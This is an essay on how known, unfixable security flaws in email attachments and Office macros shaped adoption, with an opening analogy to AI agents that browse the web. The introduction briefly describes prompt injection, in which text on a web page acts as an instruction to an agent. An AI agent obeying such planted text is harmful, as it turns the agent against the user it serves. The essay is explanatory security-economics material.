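# Unsolved security flaws and technology adoption: from email attachments and Office macros to AI agents on the open web

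## How a known security flaw can affect the spread of a technology

Some technologies have a security weakness built into their design. An email program that lets strangers send files also lets them send harmful ones. A word processor that runs small programs inside documents can also run malicious ones. Makers, buyers and attackers may all know about such a weakness for years, but nobody can remove it without removing the feature people wanted. AI agents that read web pages and act on them for a user have the same problem, because text on a page can work as an instruction to the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

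A known security flaw makes some people hesitate to trust a technology with anything valuable. But many people kept opening email attachments and running Office macros despite visible warnings, and where use did shrink, the users' own caution was often not the cause.

### Bugs and unfixed flaws

Most security news concerns bugs, which are programming mistakes that a vendor can patch without changing what the product does. The IEEE Center for Secure Design's *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* separates these implementation bugs from design flaws and says the industry has looked much harder for bugs. Some design flaws can be fixed by a redesign. A harder kind is the *unfixed flaw*, a publicly known security weakness that follows from a product's design, so that no ordinary patch can remove it while the product keeps working as intended.

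Many unfixed flaws involve *active content*, which is code carried inside something that looks like a document or a page, such as a macro in a spreadsheet or a script on a website. Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone (2008), in guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe it as code that executes when a program renders the document. They note that active content can deliver essential services but warn that attackers can exploit it. Both are possible because the computer runs code in a file that the user thinks of as something to read. A patch cannot reliably block harmful macros while allowing useful ones when both use the same commands.

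Patching does not fully solve the problem of ordinary bugs either, as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated with a calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). If a product the size of Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year testing will find about one. A far richer defender might find 100,000 in the same year, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 10 per cent.

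With an unfixed flaw, an attacker does not need even the 1,000 hours, because the weakness is public and stays open. For a while, the main protection may be that criminals have not yet tried to exploit it or have not worked out how to make money from it. The *attacker lag* is the time between a flaw becoming publicly known and criminals regularly using it, and a technology can spread widely during that time.

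### Users, frequency and tasks

*Adoption* means how many people or organisations use a technology, how often they use it, and for which tasks. These can change separately. For example, a security worry may leave the number of users unchanged but lead them to use the technology less often or for fewer tasks.

Surveys of American households picked up something like this. In July 2015 the US Census Bureau put questions about privacy and security to more than 41,000 households with at least one internet user. It did so for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency. According to Goldberg (2016), in *Lack of Trust in Internet Privacy and Security*, 45 per cent of these households had held back from at least one of four activities in the past year because of such worries: financial transactions, shopping, posting on social networks, and giving opinions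 on controversial or political subjects. Thirty per cent had held back from two or more. All of them were still online. (They had to be, as the survey asked only households with an internet user, so it gives no measure of how many people fear kept off the internet altogether.)

Households became less worried about online crime even though it did not become less common. *Nearly Three-Fourths of Online Households Continue to Have Digital Privacy and Security Concerns* (Cao, 2021) reports that the share of households holding back from online activities had fallen to 35 per cent by 2019, while the share that had suffered a breach, identity theft or similar crime stayed at about 19 per cent. The share naming identity theft as a major concern fell by nine percentage points over the four years to 2019, yet reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission rose from about 490,000 in 2015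 to over 1.3 million in 2020. People seem to have got used to the risk. Greater exposure does not obviously drive them away either, since in Goldberg's figures 9 per cent of households with one type of device reported a breach, against 31 per cent of those with five or more.

European research also finds that people who see more risk online do fewer things there. *Understanding the Influence of Cybercrime Risk* (Riek, Böhme and Moore, 2014) found that people who perceive more risk of cybercrime make less use of all three categories of online service in the study. *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance* (Riek, Böhme and Moore, 2015) attributed a substantial part of cybercrime's total cost to services that people left unused. *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level*, which draws on three pan-European surveys from 2012 to 2014,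 links experience of cybercrime to higher perceived risk, and higher perceived risk to avoidance of online banking, online shopping and unfamiliar websites. These findings come from statistical models of survey answers, so they don't show how much faster online banking would have grown with less cybercrime. They do suggest that a danger can reduce use of a technology even while the number of users keeps rising.

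### What can happen to a technology with an unfixed flaw

A user who dislikes a risk can stop using the product, use it for less, or never start. Other people can also make the decision. A *gatekeeper* is a party that can block or limit a technology for others, such as an IT department, a browser maker, a regulator or a website. Much of a gatekeeper's power lies in the *default*, the setting a product has when nobody changes it. Between them, users and gatekeepers have produced these outcomes:

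- No effect: Microsoft's Passport, a single login for many websites, had 40 million users when Anderson listed its known flaws in 2001.
- Filtering: mail systems block the types of attachment that attackers favour and let other files through.
- A changed default: Microsoft set Office to block macros in files from the internet, 27 years after macro viruses became a known problem.
- Removal: browser makers took out support for Flash and other plug-ins.
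- Isolation: operators of power grids and factories keep vulnerable control computers on separate networks.
- Delay: some organisations held off from Wi-Fi until it had stronger encryption.
- Refusal: the US Department of Defense cancelled an internet voting project in 2004 before anyone had voted with it.

An individual can delay adopting a flawed technology or refuse to use it. Filtering, default changes, removal and isolation usually require a gatekeeper, who stands to lose different things than users do. This difference explains a good deal about why insecure products sell.

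### Why people adopt insecure products

Anderson argued in his paper that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technical measures do, so better technical measures alone would not solve the problem. Some people date the field of security economics from a talk he gave in December 2001, but in *Security Economics*, a later memoir of the field, Anderson says the story is more complex and cites his work at Berkeley with the economist Hal Varian.

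His most telling example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. A comparison of four countries is not a controlled experiment, but it fits the principle that trouble is likely when the party who could protect a system does not bear the loss if it fails.

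The same principle applies to individuals. Anderson borrows an example from Varian in which attackers take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer owner may happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

Adopters put up with insecure products because the losses fall on others, but vendors build them that way more because of network effects, the tendency of some products to grow more valuable as more people use them. A word processor is worth more when everyone else can open its files. Software is also expensive to write, almost free to copy, and expensive for customers to replace. Markets like that tend to end up with one dominant firm, so vendors gain more from releasing a product early than from making it secure. Anderson sums up the resulting policy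 as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational. Strict security would even have hurt Microsoft in the 1990s by making work harder for the outside developers whose programs drew people to Windows. By the time attackers take an interest, customers have built their work around the product and would find it expensive to leave.

Buyers mostly cannot tell which vendors are insecure, so they cannot punish them for it. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Sellers know which cars are good but buyers do not, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are on offer. Security products have the same problem. Independent evaluation did not solve it,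 because under the European scheme and its successor the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and so had an incentive to look for the most lenient one.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents. In its model, each firm that deploys agents decides how much effort to spend checking their work, and bears only a fraction ϑ of the harm that unchecked work does to society. The firm stops adding effort when the next unit would cost more than ϑ times the harm it would prevent. A planner who cared about everyone would set ϑ at 1. Any lower value leads to too little checking, and as ϑ approaches zero, checking disappears. The paper predicts a "lemons market for agentic labor", in which cheap suppliers crowd out careful ones. These predictions are theoretical and depend on how small ϑ actually is.

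### Why users ignore the warnings

A vendor that cannot repair a flaw can still advise users to be careful. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that users have a sound reason to reject security advice, because following it burdens them more than the harm it would prevent. He was responding to the common complaint that users are lazy or ignorant.

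Following security advice takes every user some effort every day, but only the few who become victims suffer the harm it is meant to prevent. Advice is therefore worth following only if the effort it takes each user in a year is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. For example, if an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, advice that stopped it completely would be worth just under one second of each user's day.

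Inspecting web addresses to avoid phishing, in which criminals collect passwords through fake websites, also takes more of users' time than the losses justify. Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year at most, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. That equals 2.6 minutes of work a year at the minimum wage. If every user spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. Users' own losses averaged even less than 33 cents, because Herley found that American banks absorbed nearly all of the total. Federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 for a loss reported within two days, even if the customer had written the PIN on the card.

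Herley also argues that specialists and users talk past each other because specialists describe the worst-case harm while users respond to the average harm. The worst case is 1/p times larger, where p is the share of users who fall victim in a year. For phishing he takes p as 0.37 per cent, so specialists are warning of a harm about 270 times greater than the average user can expect.

His figures are old, and he himself complains that little was known about actual attack rates. A bigger difficulty is that losses may be small because somebody else is paying to keep them small. Clayton (2020), presenting two studies of the cost of cybercrime from 2012 and 2019, put the losses from "cybercrime" proper at around 10 cents a person and the cost of defence at around $100. That spending could be a great deal of waste, or it could be the reason the loss is only 10 cents, and the totals alone cannot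 show which. It does seem clear that losses have not grown faster than use. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a summary of the second study on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that payment fraud doubled in seven years but fell slightly as a proportion of the value of payments. This is consistent with the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's view that society copes with insecure systems.

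Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people make rational security choices when real money is at stake. They gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account that could hold up to $5. Each participant saw the exact chance of being hacked (1, 20 or 50 per cent) and could turn on a login code sent by text message, which cut that chance by 50 or 90 per cent. A script then emptied accounts in simulated hacks at the stated rate. About half of the choices maximised the participant's gain, roughly what random choice between the two options would have achieved. But people chose better when the risk was higher, and in the medium-risk games the share of best choices rose from 58 per cent in the first round to 69 per cent in the second.

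Past behaviour was the strongest influence on whether people turned the protection on, accounting for about 35 per cent of the variation. Someone who starts with a risky setting will probably keep it, so whoever picks the default has a lot of influence.

### A simple decision rule

The arguments so far fit into one inequality. Adopting a technology with an unfixed flaw pays if

b > s × p × L

where b is the yearly benefit, p is the yearly chance of a successful attack, L is the loss from one, and s is the share of that loss the adopter bears. The right-hand side is the loss the adopter can expect in an average year. Rearranged, the highest chance of attack that an adopter should tolerate is b / (s × L). The numbers below are invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

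| Adopter | Benefit b | Loss L | Share s | Highest tolerable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person at home | $300 | $2,000 | 0.25 | 60% |
| A firm, per seat | $300 | $50,000 | 1 | 0.6% |
| The same firm, restricted product | $150 | $5,000 | 1 | 3% |

The person gets the same $300 benefit from the product as the firm but can tolerate a risk a hundred times higher, partly because the person's loss would be smaller and partly because a bank or card company covers three quarters of it. If the person had to bear the whole loss, the highest tolerable risk would fall from 60 per cent to 15 per cent. The same product with the same flaw can therefore be a sensible choice for a person at home even when it is too risky for a firm.

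In the third row the firm has restricted the product, perhaps by keeping it away from payments and customer records. This halves the benefit, cuts the possible loss by nine tenths and raises the tolerable risk fivefold. The firm does best with the full product when p is below about 0.33 per cent, with the restricted one when p is between 0.33 and 3 per cent, and with neither when p is above 3 per cent. If attacks slowly become more common, then, this firm first uses the product for fewer tasks and only much later stops using it.

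A home user offered the same restriction, with half the benefit and a tenth of the loss, would prefer the unrestricted product until p passed 33 per cent. Gatekeepers who bear large losses will want limits that home users find pointless, and both can be right about their own interests.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of the rule for AI agents. It treats automation as acceptable when the expected benefit exceeds the combined total of the insurance premium, the cost of controls such as human review, the remaining risk, and a charge for rare, very large losses, which a plain average understates. According to the paper, providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damages, which in the terms above pushes the customer's s towards 1. On 1,000 records of real coding-agent sessions, controls that responded to what the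 agent was doing cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent. However, the loss figures come from the researchers' own rules, because no closed insurance claims for AI agents exist yet.

Insurance changes s directly, because the adopter replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed premium. In the simulated economy of *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), introducing insurance raised AI adoption and reduced bankruptcies. Real firms may be slower to buy insurance than the simulated ones.

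### Where the rule falls short

The hardest number to estimate is p. Participants in the bank experiment read it off a screen, but firms have to estimate it, and their own experience is a poor guide. Suppose the true chance is exactly the firm's limit of 0.6 per cent a seat, and the firm has 100 seats. If attacks strike independently, the firm has about a 55 per cent chance of getting through a year without one, and may well conclude that the risk is negligible. During the attacker lag, the risk looks even smaller. When criminals then take up the flaw, p can jump without any change in the product. It is also doubtful that attacks are independent, since every copy shares the same weakness. Xu and colleagues make a related point about insurance, that spreading cover over many customers does not remove the risk of a failure that hits them all at once.

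People also react to incidents more than to probabilities. In a later round of the American household surveys, NTIA found that 14 per cent of households that had suffered a breach had avoided an online search in the past year because of privacy worries, compared with 7 per cent of other households. One bad experience or news story can sharply reduce use even if the odds have not changed, and the effect may fade, as the worry about identity theft did.

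In organisations, the person who decides whether to use a technology is often not the person who gains or loses from it. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know are second-rate because nobody gets fired for choosing a well-known supplier. An executive can order staff to use a tool they distrust, and an IT department can ban one they like. Caution about AI agents tends to lead to conditions on their use. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, calls security a primary barrier to deployment. It lists remedies including tighter permissions, requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions, and a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can access. Each of these lowers L, and most also lower b.

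## Email attachments: filtering dangerous file types

Anyone who has a person's email address can send them any kind of file. Some attachments are programs, and on a Windows computer in the late 1990s, double-clicking an attached program ran it. The program had the same powers as the user, so it could read the address book, delete files or send mail. This was an unfixed flaw, since both the mail software and the program were working as their makers intended.

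Mail programs did not open attachments automatically, as Sue Mosher pointed out in *Outlook Tips and Techniques* (2000), so an attack needed someone to open the file. The usual advice was not to open files from strangers. Two famous viruses got round that advice by mailing themselves to each victim's contacts, so the file came from someone the recipient knew.

### Melissa and ILOVEYOU

Melissa appeared on Friday 26 March 1999 as a Word document attached to an email. GAO's *Information Security* (1999), testimony from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes what happened when a recipient opened the document and let its macro run. The macro switched off Word features that might have revealed it and copied itself into other documents the user opened. It then used Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to send the infected document to the first 50 addresses in the address book. Word macro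 viruses had existed since the Concept virus of 1995, but Melissa also mailed itself. Any of the 50 addresses could be a mailing list, and one site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. By Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organisations.

ILOVEYOU began to spread on 4 May 2000 as an email attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.VBS, which looks like a text file but has the .VBS ending of a script. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), the script sent itself to everyone in the user's address books, overwrote picture and music files and tried to install a program that stole passwords. By six that evening the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of computer attacks, had received reports of more than 420,000 affected internet hosts. The Melissa virus had taken a weekend to reach a quarter as many. GAO attributed the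 difference to ILOVEYOU's larger number of recipients and its arrival during the working week.

For most victims the main damage was losing email for a while. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million of the messages, and parts of it were without email for up to six days. The Department of Labor spent 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time on recovery, while the Department of Justice estimated fewer than 100. At Justice and some other agencies, many infected messages arrived but few people ran the attachment, because they had learned to distrust unexpected mail. Nearly everyone has to be this cautious to stop a virus that mails itself, since one careless employee can send it to everyone else.

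The worldwide figures are very rough. Early estimates of the damage from ILOVEYOU ran from $100 million to over $10 billion, and GAO said it had no basis for commenting on the total. Lost working time is hard to price, and companies rarely disclose all their losses. Counts of infected machines also vary widely. Steven Sinofsky puts the number at over 10 million computers, more than twenty times the CERT figure, in *060. ILOVEYOU*, a chapter of his memoir of running Microsoft's Office business. For Melissa, GAO (1999) still had no figures for federal agencies two months later.

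A survey of large organisations was under way when Melissa struck. *Special case* (1999), an excerpt from the survey's report, counts 3,650 infected machines among the 482,869 PCs in the sample, or less than 1 per cent. All the infected machines were in 20 organisations, where Melissa infected about 8 per cent of PCs. Cleaning up after Melissa took no more time or money than cleaning up after other large virus incidents, although a comparison with only 20 cases could easily miss a moderate difference.

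### How common infections were

That survey belonged to an annual series by the National Computer Security Association (NCSA), later called ICSA. For the 1997 survey, NCSA telephoned 300 people who were each most responsible for dealing with viruses at a North American site with at least 500 PCs (NCSA 1997). The sample included companies and government but not schools, universities, homes or small firms. The sponsors included Microsoft and the antivirus vendors McAfee, Symantec and Trend Micro. NCSA warned that respondents' estimates could be wrong by as much as 50 per cent.

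Stanford's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* lists 10 infections a month per 1,000 PCs in January and February 1996, 21 in the same months of 1997, 32 in 1998, 80 in 1999 and 91 in 2000. Bad memory alone can't explain a ninefold rise, but the individual numbers are less reliable than they look. NCSA's own report for 1997 gives about 34 for those two months, not 21. *Virus Threat's Bad And Getting Worse* (Featherly, 2000) reports that the 2000 survey also asked about a longer period, from 1998 to early 2000, and the answers averaged only about 14 encounters a month per 1,000 machines. Respondents probably forgot older incidents, so comparing a recent month with an earlier year would show growth even if there were none.

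The series also provides little evidence about the two famous outbreaks, Melissa and ILOVEYOU. Stanford's page cites Melissa as part of the reason for the jump from 32 to 80, but that virus came out in late March 1999, after the months the figure covers. The figure of 91 for early 2000 likewise predates ILOVEYOU. Infections were already climbing quickly before either virus existed, and many did not come by email. In 1997, 26 per cent of respondents blamed an email attachment for their latest infection, and most infections arrived on floppy disks. Email's share was 32 per cent in 1998 and passed half in 1999, according to Linux Today's *Study*, a summary of the ICSA survey for that year.

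### From shutdowns to blocked file types

Organisations first responded to each outbreak by switching email off. Sinofsky recalls that Microsoft shut down its mail service during Melissa. Nextgov's *Security sentries late on Love alert* (2000) reported that during ILOVEYOU, AT&T and Ford took networks offline for hours and the Department of Veterans Affairs shut down its email for a day. Another agency limited messages to 10 kilobytes because the worm took up about 15. These measures lasted only until technicians had cleaned the systems, and nobody seems to have given up email for good.

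Administrators also tried to filter out the messages by name, but this worked poorly. Within days at least 14 versions of ILOVEYOU were circulating, and those with subject lines such as "Mother's Day" and "Joke" passed the filters that agencies had set up for the original. Some agencies also blocked official warnings that mentioned the virus by name. Filtering by file type avoids both problems because it blocks script attachments regardless of the message's wording.

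Microsoft chose to filter by type. On 15 May 2000, eleven days after ILOVEYOU appeared, Microsoft (2000) announced the Outlook E-mail Security Update. The update did three things:

- It hid attachments of types that can run code, such as .exe, .bat and .vbs files, so that the user could not see, open or save them.
- It asked for permission whenever another program tried to read the address book or send mail, with "No" as the default answer.
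- It stopped most scripts inside the messages themselves from running.

Microsoft had already tried a milder approach, offering patches from July 1999 that warned users about program files and made them save a file before opening it. Sinofsky concluded from those years that people ignore warnings that interrupt their work, so the update took the decision about dangerous files away from them. In an interview published on the day of release, he was asked why the protection had not been there from the start. He replied that a software maker cannot easily prepare an update before it knows what hackers are targeting (Microsoft, 2000). That is a weak answer, because Melissa had used Outlook in the same way more than a year earlier. He gives a better explanation in his memoir, where he says that customers valued the ability to automate Outlook and complained whenever Microsoft limited it.

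Customers complained again, because the test version let companies add file types to the blocked list but not remove any. Microsoft responded by postponing the release to give administrators more control (Williams, 2000). The version released on 8 June let organisations with suitable mail servers loosen the rules, but home users could not.

The update broke a good deal of software. Mosher counted several hundred Outlook add-ins, besides the programs that companies had written for themselves, and warned that the update would cripple or change many of them. The update stopped Word from routing a document from one colleague to the next. Companies could no longer send compressed files that unpacked themselves, a practice Sinofsky says was popular. Users who synchronised a handheld computer or mobile phone with Outlook now had to approve access to the address book, and Microsoft's *OL2000*, a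 support article, warned that some synchronisation programs might not work even then. Microsoft told developers that the update could also interfere with aids for disabled users, because it stopped other software from pressing the Send button. To remove the update from Outlook 2000, users had to uninstall Outlook and install it again.

The trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner (2000) suggested that the fix might affect users more than the worms had. Mosher advised companies to wait until they had worked out the consequences. This was reasonable for a firm that ran its sales on an Outlook add-in, because the update reduced the firm's yearly benefit b in the decision rule far more than it did for someone who only read mail. Sinofsky writes that enthusiasts complained for years, though most customers eventually accepted the change.

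At first the update protected only people who downloaded it. Microsoft then built the blocking into later versions. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* lists it as a default in Outlook 2002 and Outlook 2003 and says the latest service packs blocked 71 types of attachment. Users of Office 2000 received the blocking bundled with ordinary bug fixes and could not have one without the other. ITPro Today's *The Trouble with SP2 for Microsoft Office 2000* predicted that many would install the bundle without reading the details and be shocked to find their .exe attachments gone. Most people therefore probably got the filter by upgrading, not because they had decided attachments were too dangerous.

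Many networks still let dangerous file types in. Looking back on 2003, Larry Bridwell of ICSA Labs told Datamation that companies could have avoided most of the year's virus trouble by blocking executable attachments at the edge of the network. In 2000 he had suggested blocking incoming .doc files, or even all attachments. Companies generally did not go that far because they used Word documents for ordinary business.

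Free mail services added their own protection. Hotmail began scanning its 170 million customers' mail for viruses in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *MSN Announces Comprehensive Worldwide Upgrade to MSN Hotmail* (2004). Gmail refused executable attachments from early on, and The Register (2005) reported that Gmail had added virus scanning to keep up with Yahoo and Hotmail. Google (2017) said it blocked JavaScript files too, and new defences were rejecting hundreds of millions of additional messages a day. Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* now also covers banned files inside archives, password-protected archives that contain other archives, and documents with malicious macros. Attackers had reason to try each of these once plain .exe files were blocked.

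The later ICSA surveys suggest that filtering worked, though not perfectly. In 2003 companies had 201 virus encounters and 108 infections a month for every 1,000 machines. In 2004 they had 392 encounters and 116 infections, according to TechNewsWorld's *Viruses on the Rise Despite Antivirus Software*. The share of encounters that ended in an infection therefore fell from more than half to about 30 per cent. (TechNewsWorld puts the rise in encounters at nearly 50 per cent, which does not match the 2003 figure, but infections grew more slowly than encounters either way.) Antivirus software and filters both contributed to the fall, and the surveys do not separate their effects.

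### Whether email use slowed

If fear of attachments had discouraged people from using email, the effect should have appeared after March 1999 or May 2000. The firm Messaging Online counted the world's mailboxes throughout this period.

| Year | Outbreak | Infections a month per 1,000 PCs, January–February | Mailboxes worldwide at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | | 32 | about 311 million |
| 1999 | Melissa, March | 80 | 569 million |
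| 2000 | ILOVEYOU, May | 91 | 891 million |

The number of mailboxes grew by 83 per cent in 1999, according to ClickZ's *E-Mail Continues to Take Over the World*, and the 1998 figure in the table is calculated from that rate. Growth sped up during the year. The number rose by 125 million in the first nine months, reaching 435 million at the end of September, according to ClickZ's *Internet Use Means More Mail for the Masses*. It rose by another 134 million in the last three months.

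O'Reilly's *Email* cites Messaging Online's figure of 67 per cent growth in mailboxes in 2000. The firm's earlier total of 569 million would give only 57 per cent, so it had probably revised that total down to about 534 million. Growth slowed in percentage terms, but with either total the world added more mailboxes in 2000 than in 1999, at least 320 million against about 258 million. A falling percentage is normal when a technology already has hundreds of millions of users.

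Most of the available figures for the years after 2000 are forecasts. In 2001 the research firm IDC predicted that the number of mailboxes would grow from 505 million in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2005. The Register's *Email churn surges into the tens of billions* (2001) reported this as growth of 138 per cent a year, but that is the increase over all five years, or about 19 per cent a year. IDC also expected more than 36 billion person-to-person emails a day in 2005. MediaPost's *Egads* quotes an IDC analyst who named instant messaging and shared online workspaces as the challengers to email but thought neither matched its ease of use and reach. The forecasts show that analysts expected no lasting setback from the viruses, but they don't measure what users did.

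Mailbox counts are also an imperfect measure, because one person can have several mailboxes, and someone who became afraid of attachments would stop opening them but keep the mailbox. There is some evidence that phishing made bank customers similarly cautious. In a 2004 survey by the anti-fraud company Cyota, over 80 per cent said phishing had affected their trust in email, 75 per cent were less likely to respond to email from their bank, and more than 65 per cent were less likely to sign up for or keep using its online services, according to InternetNews' *The Deadly Duo* (2004). These are stated intentions, collected by a company that sold protection against phishing, so the real change in behaviour was probably smaller.

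The clearest change was in how people sent programs to each other. In the 2000 interview, Sinofsky told customers who needed to exchange blocked files to use shared folders, internal websites or online hard drives. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, whose mail system blocks 45 file types, including .exe, .js and macro-enabled Word documents, now similarly suggests OneDrive or Google Drive. It also offers a separate service for files that are blocked or too large. Size limits therefore pushed people towards links as well, and it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to security. Links can also lead to harmful files, so the change moved some of the risk outside the mailbox.

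### Fraud without attachments, and who pays for the filters

Email still accepts messages from strangers, and the costliest attacks on it now often have no attachment to block. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, or takes over a real account, and persuades an employee to send money. IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, recorded $3 billion in losses from it in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. Alston & Bird (2026) put losses from all reported cybercrime above $20 billion, so business email compromise made up about a seventh of the total. According to CyberScoop, phishing was the most commonly reported crime, and most of the money lost to business email compromise was sent by wire transfer.

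Reported losses from ransomware, which often does involve malicious software, were only $32.3 million. Both figures depend on victims coming forward, and companies that have paid a ransom may prefer to keep quiet, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a filter for dangerous file types cannot stop an email that asks someone to change a supplier's bank details.

Because of filtering, software makers had to rewrite add-ins, and companies paid for antivirus products and for staff to manage the exceptions. Users lost a convenient way to send programs, but filtering added no daily work for them, unlike the security advice that Herley defended users for ignoring.

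Free mail services paid for virus scanning themselves for commercial reasons. Directions on Microsoft's *Hotmail Strikes Back* (2004) judged that free scanning and larger mailboxes would raise Hotmail's costs and probably reduce its subscription income in the short term. Microsoft accepted this because Google had just announced Gmail, and Hotmail's 170 million monthly visitors could leave and take its advertising revenue with them. The buyers Anderson describes could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, but email users could see a virus in their inbox and easily switch to another free service.

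## Office macros: a default changed after 27 years

Companies could block .exe attachments because their staff rarely needed to email programs to each other, but they could not block Word and Excel files, which they used for much of their ordinary business. These files can contain *macros*, small programs that automate work in a document. Melissa was a macro, and by the time it struck, Microsoft had known about macro viruses for more than three years. The company responded with a long series of warnings and settings, but until 2022 users could still run a stranger's macro with a click or two.

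### What macros do for a business

Muttik's *Macro Viruses* (1999) describes two ways to make a macro, which are recording keystrokes and writing code in the application's macro language. Office's language is Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) gives everyday examples, such as unmerging every merged cell in a spreadsheet or saving a workbook with the time in its name. Some firms use macros much more extensively. Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, mentions business systems that regularly send out reports containing macros, finance departments that share macro files, and outside software companies that supply them.

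Microsoft's *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* warned that VBA can also rename and delete files. Older macro languages were less powerful. Muttik notes that Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet macros could reach files only through the program's menus, so users would have seen a virus working on their screens, and viruses never became a problem in Lotus 1-2-3.

According to O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security*, Office can detect only that a document contains macro code, not what the code is for. A command that deletes a file might clear out old temporary reports or destroy somebody's work. Microsoft's *OFF97*, a support article for Office 97, said the only way to make sure that no VBA macro could run was to rename or delete the file that Office used to run them. Deleting it also disabled the database program Access and broke some functions in Excel.

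### The Concept virus

In December 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote two macro viruses, one for Word and one for Excel, to show that they were possible. He kept them secret, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022). In the summer of 1995 an unknown author released a macro virus called Concept, and McNamara then published his findings.

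*That didn't last!* (Ducklin, 2022) explains how Word macro viruses spread. Word ran any macro named AutoOpen whenever someone opened the document, even just to read it. The virus then copied itself into Word's default template, and from there into every document the user opened or created. Word 6 and 7 looked for macros only in files flagged as templates, so the Concept virus made Word save ordinary documents as templates. Its only visible effect was an odd dialogue box. Microsoft called it a "prank macro", and it turned up on CDs that Microsoft had issued.

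Concept soon became the most common virus in the world. NCSA's 1997 survey reported that Concept had infected 49 per cent of sites and that macro viruses of all kinds made up 80 per cent of infections. Both figures look a little high against the survey's own tables, in which 34 per cent of sites named Concept and 15 per cent reported an unspecified Word macro virus. The headline 49 per cent appears to be the sum of the two. The counts of individual viruses for early 1997 suggest that macro viruses made up closer to three quarters of infections. Even so, about 18 months after macro viruses had existed only in a researcher's files, they caused more infections than all other types combined. *Big Macro Attack* (Roll, 1997) cites a list of 530 macro viruses in April 1997, and by September 1999 Muttik put the number at about 5,000.

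Antivirus software did not stop macro viruses. NCSA argued that viruses would almost die out if 30 per cent of the world's PCs ran reasonably current, full-time protection. About 40 per cent of the PCs in its survey already had software scanning constantly in the background, but many infections came from outside, and 42 per cent of respondents blamed a floppy disk brought from somebody's home.

The survey counted infections, not Office users, so it can't show whether Office would have grown faster without Concept. The share of respondents who said their latest infection had damaged users' confidence in the system rose from 7 per cent in 1996 to 26 per cent in 1997. But macro viruses spread only when people exchange documents, and they were spreading faster every month. Office users went on mailing each other Word files, much as they went on using email after Melissa.

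### Twenty years of warnings

In Office 97, Word, Excel and PowerPoint could show a dialogue box asking the user whether to enable or disable a document's macros before opening it. Microsoft admitted that the box's usefulness depended on how well the user knew the document, and that disabling macros would stop an unfamiliar but legitimate document from working. Infected files usually came from colleagues, so familiarity was a poor guide to safety. The protection also did not cover macros in the older Excel 4.0 language (XL4), which criminals were still using in 2021.

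Office 2000 let developers digitally sign their macros and gave users a choice of security levels. According to O'Reilly's book, the default was High, which disabled every macro without a trusted signature. On paper this was stricter than the default Microsoft later chose for Office 2007. It also blocked a firm's own unsigned macros. For Office XP, Microsoft told developers who wanted to run an unsigned macro to lower the setting to Medium, and only on test machines. Microsoft's documentation for Office 2003 defined Medium as the level at which Office asked the user about each unsigned macro.

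According to Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system*, most IT departments settled on a middle ground that let their staff decide whether to run macros. Users could not get into a document until they had answered the question, so most of them dismissed the warning and got on with their work, whether the file came from the internet or from a colleague.

For Office 2007, Microsoft decided not to ask users questions they might be unable to answer. Documents now opened at once with macros disabled, and users could enable them by clicking a strip at the top called the Message Bar. Administrators could also name trusted folders whose files ran without any warning. This was much less annoying, but the same Microsoft document treats the new default as equivalent to the old Medium setting, so an unsigned macro that Office 2000 would have refused could now run after a couple of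 clicks. The new design may also have helped attackers because users, who previously had to decide before they saw the document, could now read it first, including whatever the attacker had written there to persuade them.

Office 2010 added Protected View, which opens files from risky places in a sandbox where the user can read them but no macro can run. The user leaves it by clicking a button marked "Enable Editing".

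According to Check Point Research, macro malware was already rare at that point. Criminals had turned professional after 2000 and made money by recording keystrokes and intercepting web traffic, which VBA could not do. Macro malware came back in the early 2010s because users had learned not to run programs that arrived by email, and criminals had noticed that a macro could download a program to do the stealing.

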